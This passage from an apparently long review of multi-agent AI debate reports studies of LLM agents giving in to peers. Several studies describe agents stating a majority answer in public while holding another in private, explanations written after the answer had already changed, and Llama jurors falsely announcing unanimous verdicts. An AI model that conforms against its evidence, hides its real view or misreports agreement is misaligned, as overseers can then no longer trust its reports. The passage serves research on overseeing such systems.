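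Hao and colleagues attributed a change to peers only if the agent had kept its answer when alone and then switched to an answer that a peer had given. Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when alone, 960 (29.3%) switched to a peer's answer once the agent saw its peers' answers. Another 487 switched only when the agent also saw the peers' reasoning.

| When the agent changed | Corrections | Harmful changes | From one wrong answer to another |
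|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Not alone, but on seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only on seeing peers' reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Agents made about 60% of the corrections in the table without any input from peers. Agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning made slightly more harmful changes than corrections. This doesn't prove that showing agents arguments is worse than showing them answers, because the last row includes only agents that had kept their answers in the other two conditions.

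The control's result depends on how its request is worded. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to "answer again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider". If the control uses a milder request than the debate, peers will therefore look more influential than they are.

Chance also affects the result. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of those science questions three times from scratch, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Suppose an agent is equally likely to give either of two answers each time it is asked. Half the time it will keep its answer in the control, and in half of those cases it will then switch by chance after seeing its peers' answers. That switch would be wrongly attributed to the peers. The 29.3% probably includes some changes of this kind, and repeating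 the control several times for each agent would reveal many of them.

### Why better individual answers left the vote unchanged

Individual agents improved when they read their peers' reasoning, but the majority vote improved only as much as it did when the agents reconsidered alone.

| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
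| Round 0 | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

An extra right answer changes the result of a majority vote only if it gives the right answer a majority. Suppose five agents answer three questions, then revise their answers. The number of right answers rises from three to five on the first question, falls from three to two on the second, and rises from two to three on the third. The total rises from eight to ten, but the vote is still right on two of the three questions.

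In the experiment, when agents saw each other's full reasoning instead of reconsidering alone, the vote went from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. Accuracy was therefore the same, but the agents used 57% more tokens.

Another test helps explain why so many individual corrections had no effect on the vote. Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. The researchers then wrote the answers of four peers for each agent, varying how many were right.

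| Right answers among four peers | Agents that then answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Peers corrected an agent most reliably when three of them were right, but three right answers already win the vote in a group of five, so correcting another agent doesn't change the result. A correction would have mattered more when one peer was right and three agreed on a wrong answer, but corrections were much less common in that case. In the original debates, 49.2% of the agents that started wrong and stayed wrong when working alone had no right peer, and only 11.3% had a majority of right peers.

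The number of peers with the same answer didn't fully explain why agents switched. Hao and colleagues compared right and wrong agents with equal support for their initial answers, counting only wrong agents that had at least one right peer. After seeing only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer, while 24.4% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. Agents in this condition therefore had some tendency to move towards the truth, but they can do so only when a peer has the right answer.

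### Differences between models

Hao and colleagues repeated the main experiment with two other models. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its disputed MMLU-Pro answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers. The peers may have stabilised some agents and swayed others, but subtracting one rate from the other would hide this and suggest that their influence was negative. An overseer therefore needs to compare what each agent did in the two conditions, as well as the overall rates.

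Peers caused about as many corrections as harmful changes in both DeepSeek (40 and 39) and Qwen (39 and 37). The advantage for corrections was statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

The models also differed in what led them to change their answers. In another test, one invented peer presented a wrong answer in one of four ways, by stating it, asserting that it was correct, adding generic text about how well it fitted the question, or giving a plausible but false argument for it. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

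| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A specific false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to give in and DeepSeek less likely. All three models were most susceptible to the specific false argument, but it was also the longest message, and its length may have contributed. The rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving in. They also told each model that its previous answer was the right one, even though in 193 of the 500 cases GPT-4o had originally given the answer that the peer was pushing.

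Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. When four scripted peers agreed on a wrong answer, individual models abandoned between 1.8% and 83.7% of their correct answers. Models that were more accurate on their own tended to resist this pressure better, but size made no difference.

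### Why telling agents to hold firm has a cost

An overseer might try to prevent harmful changes with a warning. Hao and colleagues warned the fifth of agents that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer, judging by round 0 information such as the agent's confidence and the size of the largest opposing camp. They told these agents not to switch merely because others had chosen a different option, and to change only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong.

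In this group, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, corrections by 2.1 and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The predictor could identify agents that were likely to switch, but was much worse at identifying which switches would do harm. Hao and colleagues also gave the same kind of warning to agents that had started with the right answer and were at high risk of switching. This raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%, but selecting those agents required the answer key, which an overseer would not have.

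Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off across their 23 models. They measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong one, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it replaces when its peers are all right. Each of five prompts that demanded an immediate answer raised resistance on MMLU and lowered receptivity. The prompt with the largest effect raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. That prompt would lower a group's accuracy unless right agents faced wrong peers at least about twice as often as wrong agents faced right ones.

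Letting the model reason before it answered was the exception. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can often work out the answer, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend mainly on recall, it had no clear effect on either. A model that can't check an answer may be unable to tell a confident peer who is right from one who is wrong, but a derivation gives it evidence that doesn't come from the group. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, private critique gives direction to a debate in the same way.

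Reasoning helps only if the model can do it correctly. On graduate-level science questions, where the 23 models averaged 36.9% accuracy on their own, reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0 points. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that reasoning cut conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%, but that figure measures only resistance, not receptivity.

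### Conformity without a speaker

A peer's message contains an answer and names who gave it. Hao and colleagues' control removes both, so it can't show which one made the agent change its answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed only the speaker. Six small open models answered a question, read a few inserted lines and answered again. The table shows how often they abandoned a correct first answer.

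| What the model read between its two answers | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named, conversational peers | 66.8% |
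| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect occurred even when the lines weren't attributed to anyone. Attributing them to an expert panel added 12.9 points, while attributing them to numbered people made them less persuasive than leaving them unattributed. Neutral reminders and lines naming a nonexistent option had much smaller effects, so the models weren't just reacting to more text or to any option letter.

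These rates still include some changes that have nothing to do with persuasion. When the six unattributed lines asserted the right answer, models that had already chosen it switched to another answer in 25.7% of cases, so inserting the lines evidently changed some answers even when the lines supported them. Hu and Qu read each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the options, without letting it reason first. Larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

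*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports the finding that the text itself matters. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a lone agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while filler and irrelevant passages changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception.

An agent may have good reason to treat an unattributed statement as evidence, but in a debate it risks counting the same evidence several times. Hu and Qu found that a single wrong line with no speaker changed 91.6% of right answers in one test, while six named speakers changed 62.7%. An agent may therefore respond as strongly to one repeated claim as to several independent opinions. If three agents have copied an answer from a fourth, their agreement adds no support for it, but a reader may still be swayed by seeing it four times.

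### Debates with newer models

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) extended the no-peer control to several rounds. Three copies of a model either debated or reconsidered their answers alone, in both cases for three rounds. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and the older Llama-3.1-8B.

Debate beat the round 0 vote by 1.2 points with Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically unclear 0.5 points with Llama. Compared with having agents reconsider alone, debate raised the share of questions that ended in wrong consensus by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. When groups that began split two to one reached agreement, they chose the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

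In a longer run of twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that started in disagreement ended unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone. By the measure of effective independent agents described earlier, three debaters were then equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents, and three agents working alone to 1.70 to 2.10. Agreement reached without communication is therefore better evidence than agreement reached after a debate.

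Batra and colleagues also tested whether agents change their minds while they reason. They made each agent answer right after it read the messages, before it could write any reasoning. When Qwen changed its answer during debate, this forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer alone. The gap was smaller for Llama, at 52.4% against 35.4%. So in many cases, the agent chose its new answer before it wrote the reasoning to explain the change.

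Agents can still be influenced by their peers' arguments. When Batra and colleagues split the peers' messages into parts, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the messages' influence on Qwen and the bare answers for the rest. The arguments an agent reads may therefore change its answer before it writes any of its own. To find out what caused a change, an overseer should remove parts of the messages the agent received and ask again, because the agent's explanation may leave out the real cause.

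All three of these models are small. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, larger models from 2026, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three. In the two-member debates, agents switched options in 4% to 5% of the turns compared. Across all the debates, 92% to 97% of final choices matched the initial ones.

Those agents' views may have shifted without changing their choices. In one test, Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier position after reading either a peer's objection or neutral filler of similar length. The filler controlled for the effect of a longer prompt. In 46 of 55 cases, the model's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" when it read the objection. A second model, Inkling, rarely changed its rating.

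The low rate of switching doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problems seen in GPT-4o. The experiment used opinion questions with no right answers, and it had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone. It therefore can't show how often a frontier model would change a factual answer without peers, or whether its peers would correct more errors than they caused.

### The control an overseer needs

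Before concluding that the debate persuaded an agent to change its answer, an overseer should ask the same agent to reconsider its previous answer without the other agents' messages. The request should use the same wording as in the debate and allow the same amount of reasoning and number of rounds. The overseer should repeat this test several times, since an agent that keeps its answer once may change it on another try. If the agent often makes the same change alone, the change is weak evidence that the debate persuaded it.

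If the agent keeps its answer alone but changes it in debate, the messages probably had an effect. To find out which part mattered, the overseer can show the agent:

- the peers' answers without their reasoning, to see whether the arguments mattered
- the same text without names, to see whether the speakers mattered
- unrelated text of the same length, to see whether a longer prompt was enough

Bertalanič and Fortuna used a version of the last check, replacing peers' reasoning with reasoning about other problems. This text may still show an agent a useful method, so the comparison isn't completely neutral.

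These checks can show that peers moved an agent, but not that they moved it towards the truth. For that, the overseer needs a set of questions with known answers, and should compare debate with reconsidering alone on the decision that counts:

benefit from peers = accuracy of the vote after debate − accuracy of the vote after reconsidering alone.

For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, debate had no benefit over letting each agent reconsider alone. Both raised the vote's accuracy by 1.1 points over round 0, so comparing debate only with round 0 would have wrongly credited the exchange with the gain. Reconsidering alone also used fewer tokens. Averaged over all the questions, it added about 970 tokens per question to round 0, while a debate round with full reasoning added about 3,520. When the two produce equally accurate votes, an overseer can skip the exchange and let each agent reconsider alone.

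## Experiments on dissent that is withheld or outvoted

A debate can end with a wrong answer even when one agent has the right one. The majority may outvote that agent, or the agent may state the majority's answer in the debate while giving a different one in private. An overseer who accepts the final vote without checking further will miss both cases.

### How often the outvoted agent is right

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions on science, mathematics, common sense and general facts. After round 0 and two rounds of debate, the agents were still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%). The lone agent was right on 175 of those questions (25.5%).

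The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. An overseer who could pick out all 175 cases where the minority was right would raise accuracy by ten points, to 84.3%. But most lone agents were wrong. By He and colleagues' count, always siding with the lone agent would correct 175 decisions and make 511 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 19.2 points.

Lone dissenters were wrong 2.9 times as often as they were right. Overturning these votes therefore raises accuracy only if the overseer is more than 2.9 times as likely to side with a right dissenter as with a wrong one. Another round of debate likewise helps only if right dissenters are more than 2.9 times as likely as wrong ones to win over the majority.

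The required ratio depends on the subject. On commonsense questions, the lone agent was right in 47.0% of the splits, so a ratio just above 1.1 would be enough. On puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, it was right in only 14.0%, so the ratio would have to exceed 6.

### Deciding which votes to overturn

He and colleagues trained a classifier to make this choice from 22 features of the debate record:

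- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the lone agent held its position throughout, whether each side added new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers in round 0.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which read both sides' reasoning without the answer key and noted, for example, whether the minority had found an error.

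The classifier, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that the minority is right. It overturns a vote only when this estimate passes a threshold. He and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test and required it to leave at least 95% of correct majority votes unchanged.

The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly (81.2%), and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. It overturned the vote in 22.3% of the cases where the minority was correct and in only 1.8% of those where the minority was wrong. The other 136 correct minorities remained outvoted.

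He and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each full debate and choose the answer itself. This judge corrected 70 wrong decisions but overturned 94 correct ones, so accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The researchers attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. The counts also suggest a simpler reason, that the judge could tell correct minorities from wrong ones to some degree but not well enough. It sided with 40.0% of the correct minorities and 18.4% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.2, but wrong minorities were three times as common. It also had to name an answer every time, while the classifier could leave the vote unchanged when unsure.

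The classifier relied most on features that counted endorsements of each side's reasoning. Without GPT-4o's eight features, the gain fell only from 1.7 to 1.4 points. The way agents argue therefore contains information that the vote count leaves out, but the size of the gain is uncertain because He and colleagues picked each threshold using the same predictions on which they measured the result. A single threshold for all six tests, also picked afterwards, gained 1.1 points. An overseer would need similar questions with known answers to set a threshold, and could send borderline cases to a person.

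### When agents say one thing in private and another in public

The classifier can only help dissenters who speak up. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had the right answer and stopped stating it. In each of 480 cases, in areas such as financial compliance and content moderation, four copies of a model chose to proceed, block or refer the case for review. Each agent decided alone, then again after reading comments that hinted at a wrong option without reporting any votes.

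All nine models became less accurate after reading the comments. Gemini-3.5-Flash fell from 77.6% to 61.2%, and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 47.3% of the cases with Qwen-2.5-7B, at least three agents were right alone, but at most one was right after reading the comments.

The researchers then showed each agent what the others had decided alone. Depending on the model, 62% to 100% of the agents that had dropped a correct decision returned to it. This remedy adds little work for an overseer, because round 0 already collects independent answers. However, most of the private decisions in this experiment were correct. If most are wrong, showing them would put more pressure on the agent that is right.

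Open dissent from one agent may not be enough to get others who privately disagree to speak up. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a policy and told them that they wanted to fit in. In discussion, 64% to 94% of these agents supported the policy or stayed neutral. One agent then objected openly and asked whether it was alone. For seven of the eight models, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the scenarios. The instructions explain some of the conformity, but 52% to 92% of the agents still conformed when YS removed both the wish to fit in and the hint that everyone else agreed. An overseer who wants to know how many agents disagree should ask each one separately.

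### How withholding stops a correct minority from growing

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of when a correct minority can win over a group. Every agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, each either right or wrong, and in every round it sees what several other agents stated. Five quantities describe its behaviour:

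- *c*, the withholding rate, is the chance that an agent whose belief differs from the majority it sees states the majority's answer.
- *a*, the internalization rate, is the chance that an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer as its own belief.
- *ρ* sets how readily agents that state their own belief reconsider it. The chance is *ρ* times the share of visible statements that disagree with them.
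- *r* is the chance that an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer.
- *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1) is the net correction rate, which is positive if reconsidering leads to the right answer more often than to the wrong one.

Suppose almost every agent in a large group is wrong, so a correct agent sees only wrong statements. The correct agent withholds its dissent with probability *c*, and if it does, it loses its correct belief with probability *a*. Withholding therefore shrinks the correct minority by an expected fraction *ca*.

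With probability 1 − *c* the agent speaks. Since everyone it sees disagrees, it reconsiders with probability *ρ* and ends up wrong with probability 1 − *r*. But its statement also makes others reconsider, and on average it converts *ρr* of them. The net effect of speaking is (1 − *c*)(*ρr* − *ρ*(1 − *r*)), which equals (1 − *c*)*γ*. So in each round the minority is multiplied by

growth factor = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

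The minority grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* is larger than *ca*, which happens when *c* is below the critical withholding rate

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

If *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, then *γ* = 0.6 and *c*\* is about 0.55. When agents withhold 40% of the time, the growth factor is 1.16 a round, so the minority grows. When they withhold 70% of the time, the factor is 0.83 and the minority shrinks. Above *c*\*, a small correct minority dies out, though one that starts close to half the group may still win.

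The formula also shows when honesty makes no difference. If agents never internalize what they state (*a* = 0), *c*\* is 1, so the minority can grow at any level of withholding short of total silence. If reconsidering is no better than chance (*r* = 0.5), *γ* is zero and the minority can't grow even when everyone speaks openly.

### What an early stop can cost

At 16% a round, a correct minority needs about eleven rounds to grow from 2% of a large group to 10%. This estimate is optimistic because the growth factor ignores a delay. In the full equations of Mansuri and colleagues, agents read statements that reflect beliefs from the previous round. The delay cuts growth to about 11% a round and raises the time needed to about fourteen rounds, but it doesn't change *c*\*.

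The table follows the full equations for *c* = 0.4, with each agent seeing three others.

| Round | Privately hold the right answer | State the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 14 | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| 35 | 64% | 55% |

After three rounds, private support for the right answer has grown by about 70%, but fewer agents state it than at the start. An overseer who watches only the statements would see a shrinking minority and stop the debate, making the wrong answer final even though the right one would win the vote by round 35.

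If agents withheld 70% of the time instead, about 0.7% of them would state the right answer after three rounds, and waiting would not help. At that point, the two cases would differ by about one visible dissenter in a group of 100. Asking agents in private would distinguish the cases better, because private support for the right answer would be rising in one group and falling in the other.

The growth factor holds only while the minority is small, because it assumes that an agent with the right answer never sees a majority that agrees with it. It also describes averages in a very large group. One dissenter among five agents is 20% of the group, and chance matters far more in a group that small. The example shows how a discussion can make hidden progress, but an overseer can't use it to work out how many rounds a debate among five agents needs.

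### Testing the critical rate on AI teams

Mansuri and colleagues tested their model with a hidden-profile task, in which the shared evidence favours a wrong answer. Anthropic's four agents faced the same kind of test. Here, five agents act as a hiring panel and count positive findings about two candidates. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents privately hold two more for the stronger candidate and one more for the weaker, so they favour the weaker by four to three. A few informed agents hold four more for the stronger and one more for the weaker, so they favour the stronger by five to four. Pooling all the findings would show everyone that the stronger candidate is better.

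The panel talked for three rounds. In each round, every agent gave the panel a recommendation and could reveal one private finding. Each agent was also asked separately for its recommendation again and told that nobody on the panel would see its reply. Nine models did this under three conditions, in which agents were asked to be honest, given no extra instruction, or told to value agreement and avoid friction.

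Agents withheld more when the instructions favoured agreement. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the further the withholding rate was above *c*\*, the less discussion improved on the round 0 vote. The same pattern appeared on medical diagnosis and on a separate set of hidden-profile tasks. The relation was unclear on multi-step factual questions, where teams gained even though the model predicted no recovery.

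The mathematical model underestimates how often a team recovers from a wrong initial majority, partly because it doesn't include the spread of evidence. In the experiments, a revealed finding stays visible and can change everyone's count. *c*\* is therefore more useful for ranking teams than for predicting whether a particular team will recover.

Mansuri and colleagues tested whether withholding causes the loss by changing what four models said in public. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's answer, discussion had almost no benefit. When they replaced each public answer with the agent's own private answer, the benefit increased only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones, so this replacement could not help them.

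This also shows a problem with the measured withholding rate. It counts every agent whose last private answer opposed the majority and whose next statement agrees with the majority, even if the agent's private answer changed too. In models that reason before answering, the private answer had also changed in most of the counted cases, and the evidence on display usually favoured the majority. A high rate may therefore mean that agents were persuaded rather than hiding their views.

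Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion in all six models where the researchers tried it, though one model only allowed them to turn it down. With reasoning on, agents were often quicker to accept the majority's answer in private as well, and they corrected fewer mistakes. Reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice. Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning helped models judge their peers' answers in mathematics. On the hiring panel, however, an agent can't work out findings that others haven't revealed, so careful reasoning from its own evidence may only make the wrong choice look better supported. For questions that one agent can solve alone, switching reasoning off could lower accuracy by more than discussion raises it.

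### What agents that give in still represent

A private answer is still part of the model's output, and it may depend on how the overseer asks. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of disagreement in the internal activity of four open models. They asked questions that take two steps to answer, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The intermediate step, Spain, never appears in the conversation. After an agent correctly answered "Madrid", three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome.

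Ni and Zou then used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the words the model is poised to produce. Their score was how often the original intermediate step ranked among the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated place did. A score of zero means no detectable trace of that step.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Trace | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Trace |
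|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the models kept a clear trace of Spain while stating the peers' answer, and all four did when Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the trace brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% for strengthening an unrelated place. Strengthening the trace had no effect in the other two models.

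However, an agent can represent a premise without believing it. The agents that gave in also represented the intermediate step behind their peers' answer. A missing trace also proves little, because the trace nearly vanished in three of the models when a coordinator ordered them to state a particular answer. When the models debated freely, picking the answers with the strongest internal traces was no more accurate in the first round than counting stated answers. An overseer therefore can't yet rely on these readings to choose answers more accurately than a vote would.

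Hiding an agent's earlier answer raised the smaller Qwen model's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. Three of the four models gave in less when they could see their earlier answers, but Llama gave in more, so an overseer should test this on the models in use.

### Evidence that never reaches the discussion

Psychologists developed hidden-profile tasks in the 1980s to study why human groups fail to pool what they know. A meta-analysis of 65 studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on these tasks than when every member had all the information.

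In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did significantly better, even when no member had started with the right choice. A dissenter who is wrong may therefore improve a discussion, though not a vote, by giving people a reason to share what they know.

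Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran the same three tasks with human groups and with groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups of agents from 15 models averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Some newer models do much better, as Mythos 5 did in the experiment Azhar and Warren describe.

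Giving GPT-4.1 more rounds had no consistent effect on accuracy, which was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty, though these figures come from only three tasks and have wide margins of error. Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The benefit of dissent that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found came from people who actually preferred different candidates. An agent told to disagree may disrupt a group that was already sharing its evidence well.

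Disclosure worked much more reliably. When Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its facts at the start of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A milder protocol raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0%. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then the group voted. An overseer who suspects that agents are holding back evidence should therefore ask for it before adding rounds or appointing a dissenter.

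### Facts that drop out as agents agree

Even when agents share evidence, it may drop out of the debate. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 1,754 moral dilemmas and news issues into short factual statements and had GPT-5 mark the ones that could change a reader's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's response, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read each other's responses. The agents' positions moved closer together as the facts disappeared.

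On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents that read one another's responses lost 67.8% of the critical facts, while those that answered for three rounds without interacting lost 19.2%, so longer exchanges alone don't explain the loss. Agents tended to keep general statements and drop specific details. GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the issue in 58.4% of the news cases and 64.5% of the moral dilemmas.

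Wan and colleagues also ran debates on dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. The groups got 19.2% of them wrong. Lost facts may explain some of these errors, but some would be likely in any second attempt because the test included only cases that the single model got right.

Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts, so an overseer who sees lasting disagreement can't assume that the agents still have the evidence to resolve it. Mixing models from different developers helped somewhat. These groups kept 59.8% of the critical facts on news issues, compared with 35.7% for groups that mixed GPT versions.

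Extra rounds give a correct minority time to grow, but they also give the group time to drop the detail that would prove the minority right. A fact counts as lost here when it is missing from the agents' latest responses, so it is still in the earlier transcript. The overseer can keep a running list of stated facts and show it to the agents in every round, much as Mansuri and colleagues did with the findings their hiring panel revealed.

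## What transcripts of stalled discussions show

How often AI agents get stuck depends heavily on their task and on the roles their instructions assign. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, ran 18 simulated jury trials, only one of which reached a verdict. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had groups of agents work on exam questions, translations and summaries, and 99% of them reached a first agreement within two rounds.

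### Juries that could not agree

Ersoz based the trials on the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a teenager accused of killing his father. Twelve copies of one model played the jurors. They read the same eight pieces of evidence, and each had a persona from the film with its own temperament and arguments. In most trials the persona also set a starting vote, guilty for eleven jurors and not guilty for one. The jurors voted after every twelve messages. A trial ended when they were unanimous. It also ended when three successive votes passed without a change, and Ersoz recorded that outcome as a hung jury.

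The table shows the average number of changed votes per trial, with three trials in each cell.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned starting votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned starting votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned votes and an instruction to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The only verdict was an acquittal by a Llama jury without assigned votes. Its jurors changed their votes only six times, so at least six of them must have favoured acquittal in the first vote. Reversing an 11–1 split takes at least eleven vote changes, and no trial had more than eight.

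In every trial the jurors cited at least six of the eight pieces of evidence, but they did not change their votes more often in trials where they cited more. Jurors rarely referred to what another juror had just said, and Ersoz calls the result "parallel monologues". Some Llama jurors, often the foreman, announced a unanimous verdict when the jury had not reached one, or ended a message with "THE END". An overseer should count the votes rather than rely on an agent's statement that the group agrees.

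The stopping rule ended a discussion after 36 messages without a change, an average of three per juror. Ersoz argues that this separates a real impasse from a lack of time. But no stalled jury continued to the limit of 150 messages, so nobody knows how many would have changed later.

The personas probably explain much of the rigidity. One juror's instructions describe him as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", and another's say he has no interest in the evidence. A model that follows such instructions well will not change its vote.

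Ersoz explains the gap between the two models differently. On this account, GPT-4o had more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, and so learned to treat abandoning a position as undesirable. Comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't test this, and OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training. The explanation also fits badly with the experiment by Hao and colleagues, where GPT-4o readily changed its exam answers, which suggests that its firmness as a juror doesn't reflect a general rigidity.

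Personas don't always produce deadlock either. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza gave agents distinct personas and incentives and had them discuss difficult topics. The agents tended strongly towards consensus, with an average semantic agreement above 0.88. But this score compares the meaning of texts, so two jurors who discuss the same knife and vote differently might also score highly.

### Why one study found only five refusals to revise

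Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance, coding and ethics, mostly with groups of three to seven agents. They classified the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each transcript and labelled what had gone wrong. A debate could receive several labels.

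| Label | What it covers | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | Agents agree without checking the answer | 1,913 (59.6%) |
| Anchor-driven recovery failure | The group keeps an early wrong answer despite a chance to correct it | 1,067 (33.2%) |
| Oscillating consensus | The group keeps switching or splitting between answers | 834 (26.0%) |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | Agents notice a disagreement but don't resolve it correctly | 631 (19.7%) |
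| Low-signal contribution | An agent repeats others or adds little | 186 (5.8%) |
| Weakly challenged reasoning | Agents let weak arguments pass | 156 (4.9%) |
| Refusal to revise | Agents keep incompatible positions despite counterarguments | 5 (0.2%) |

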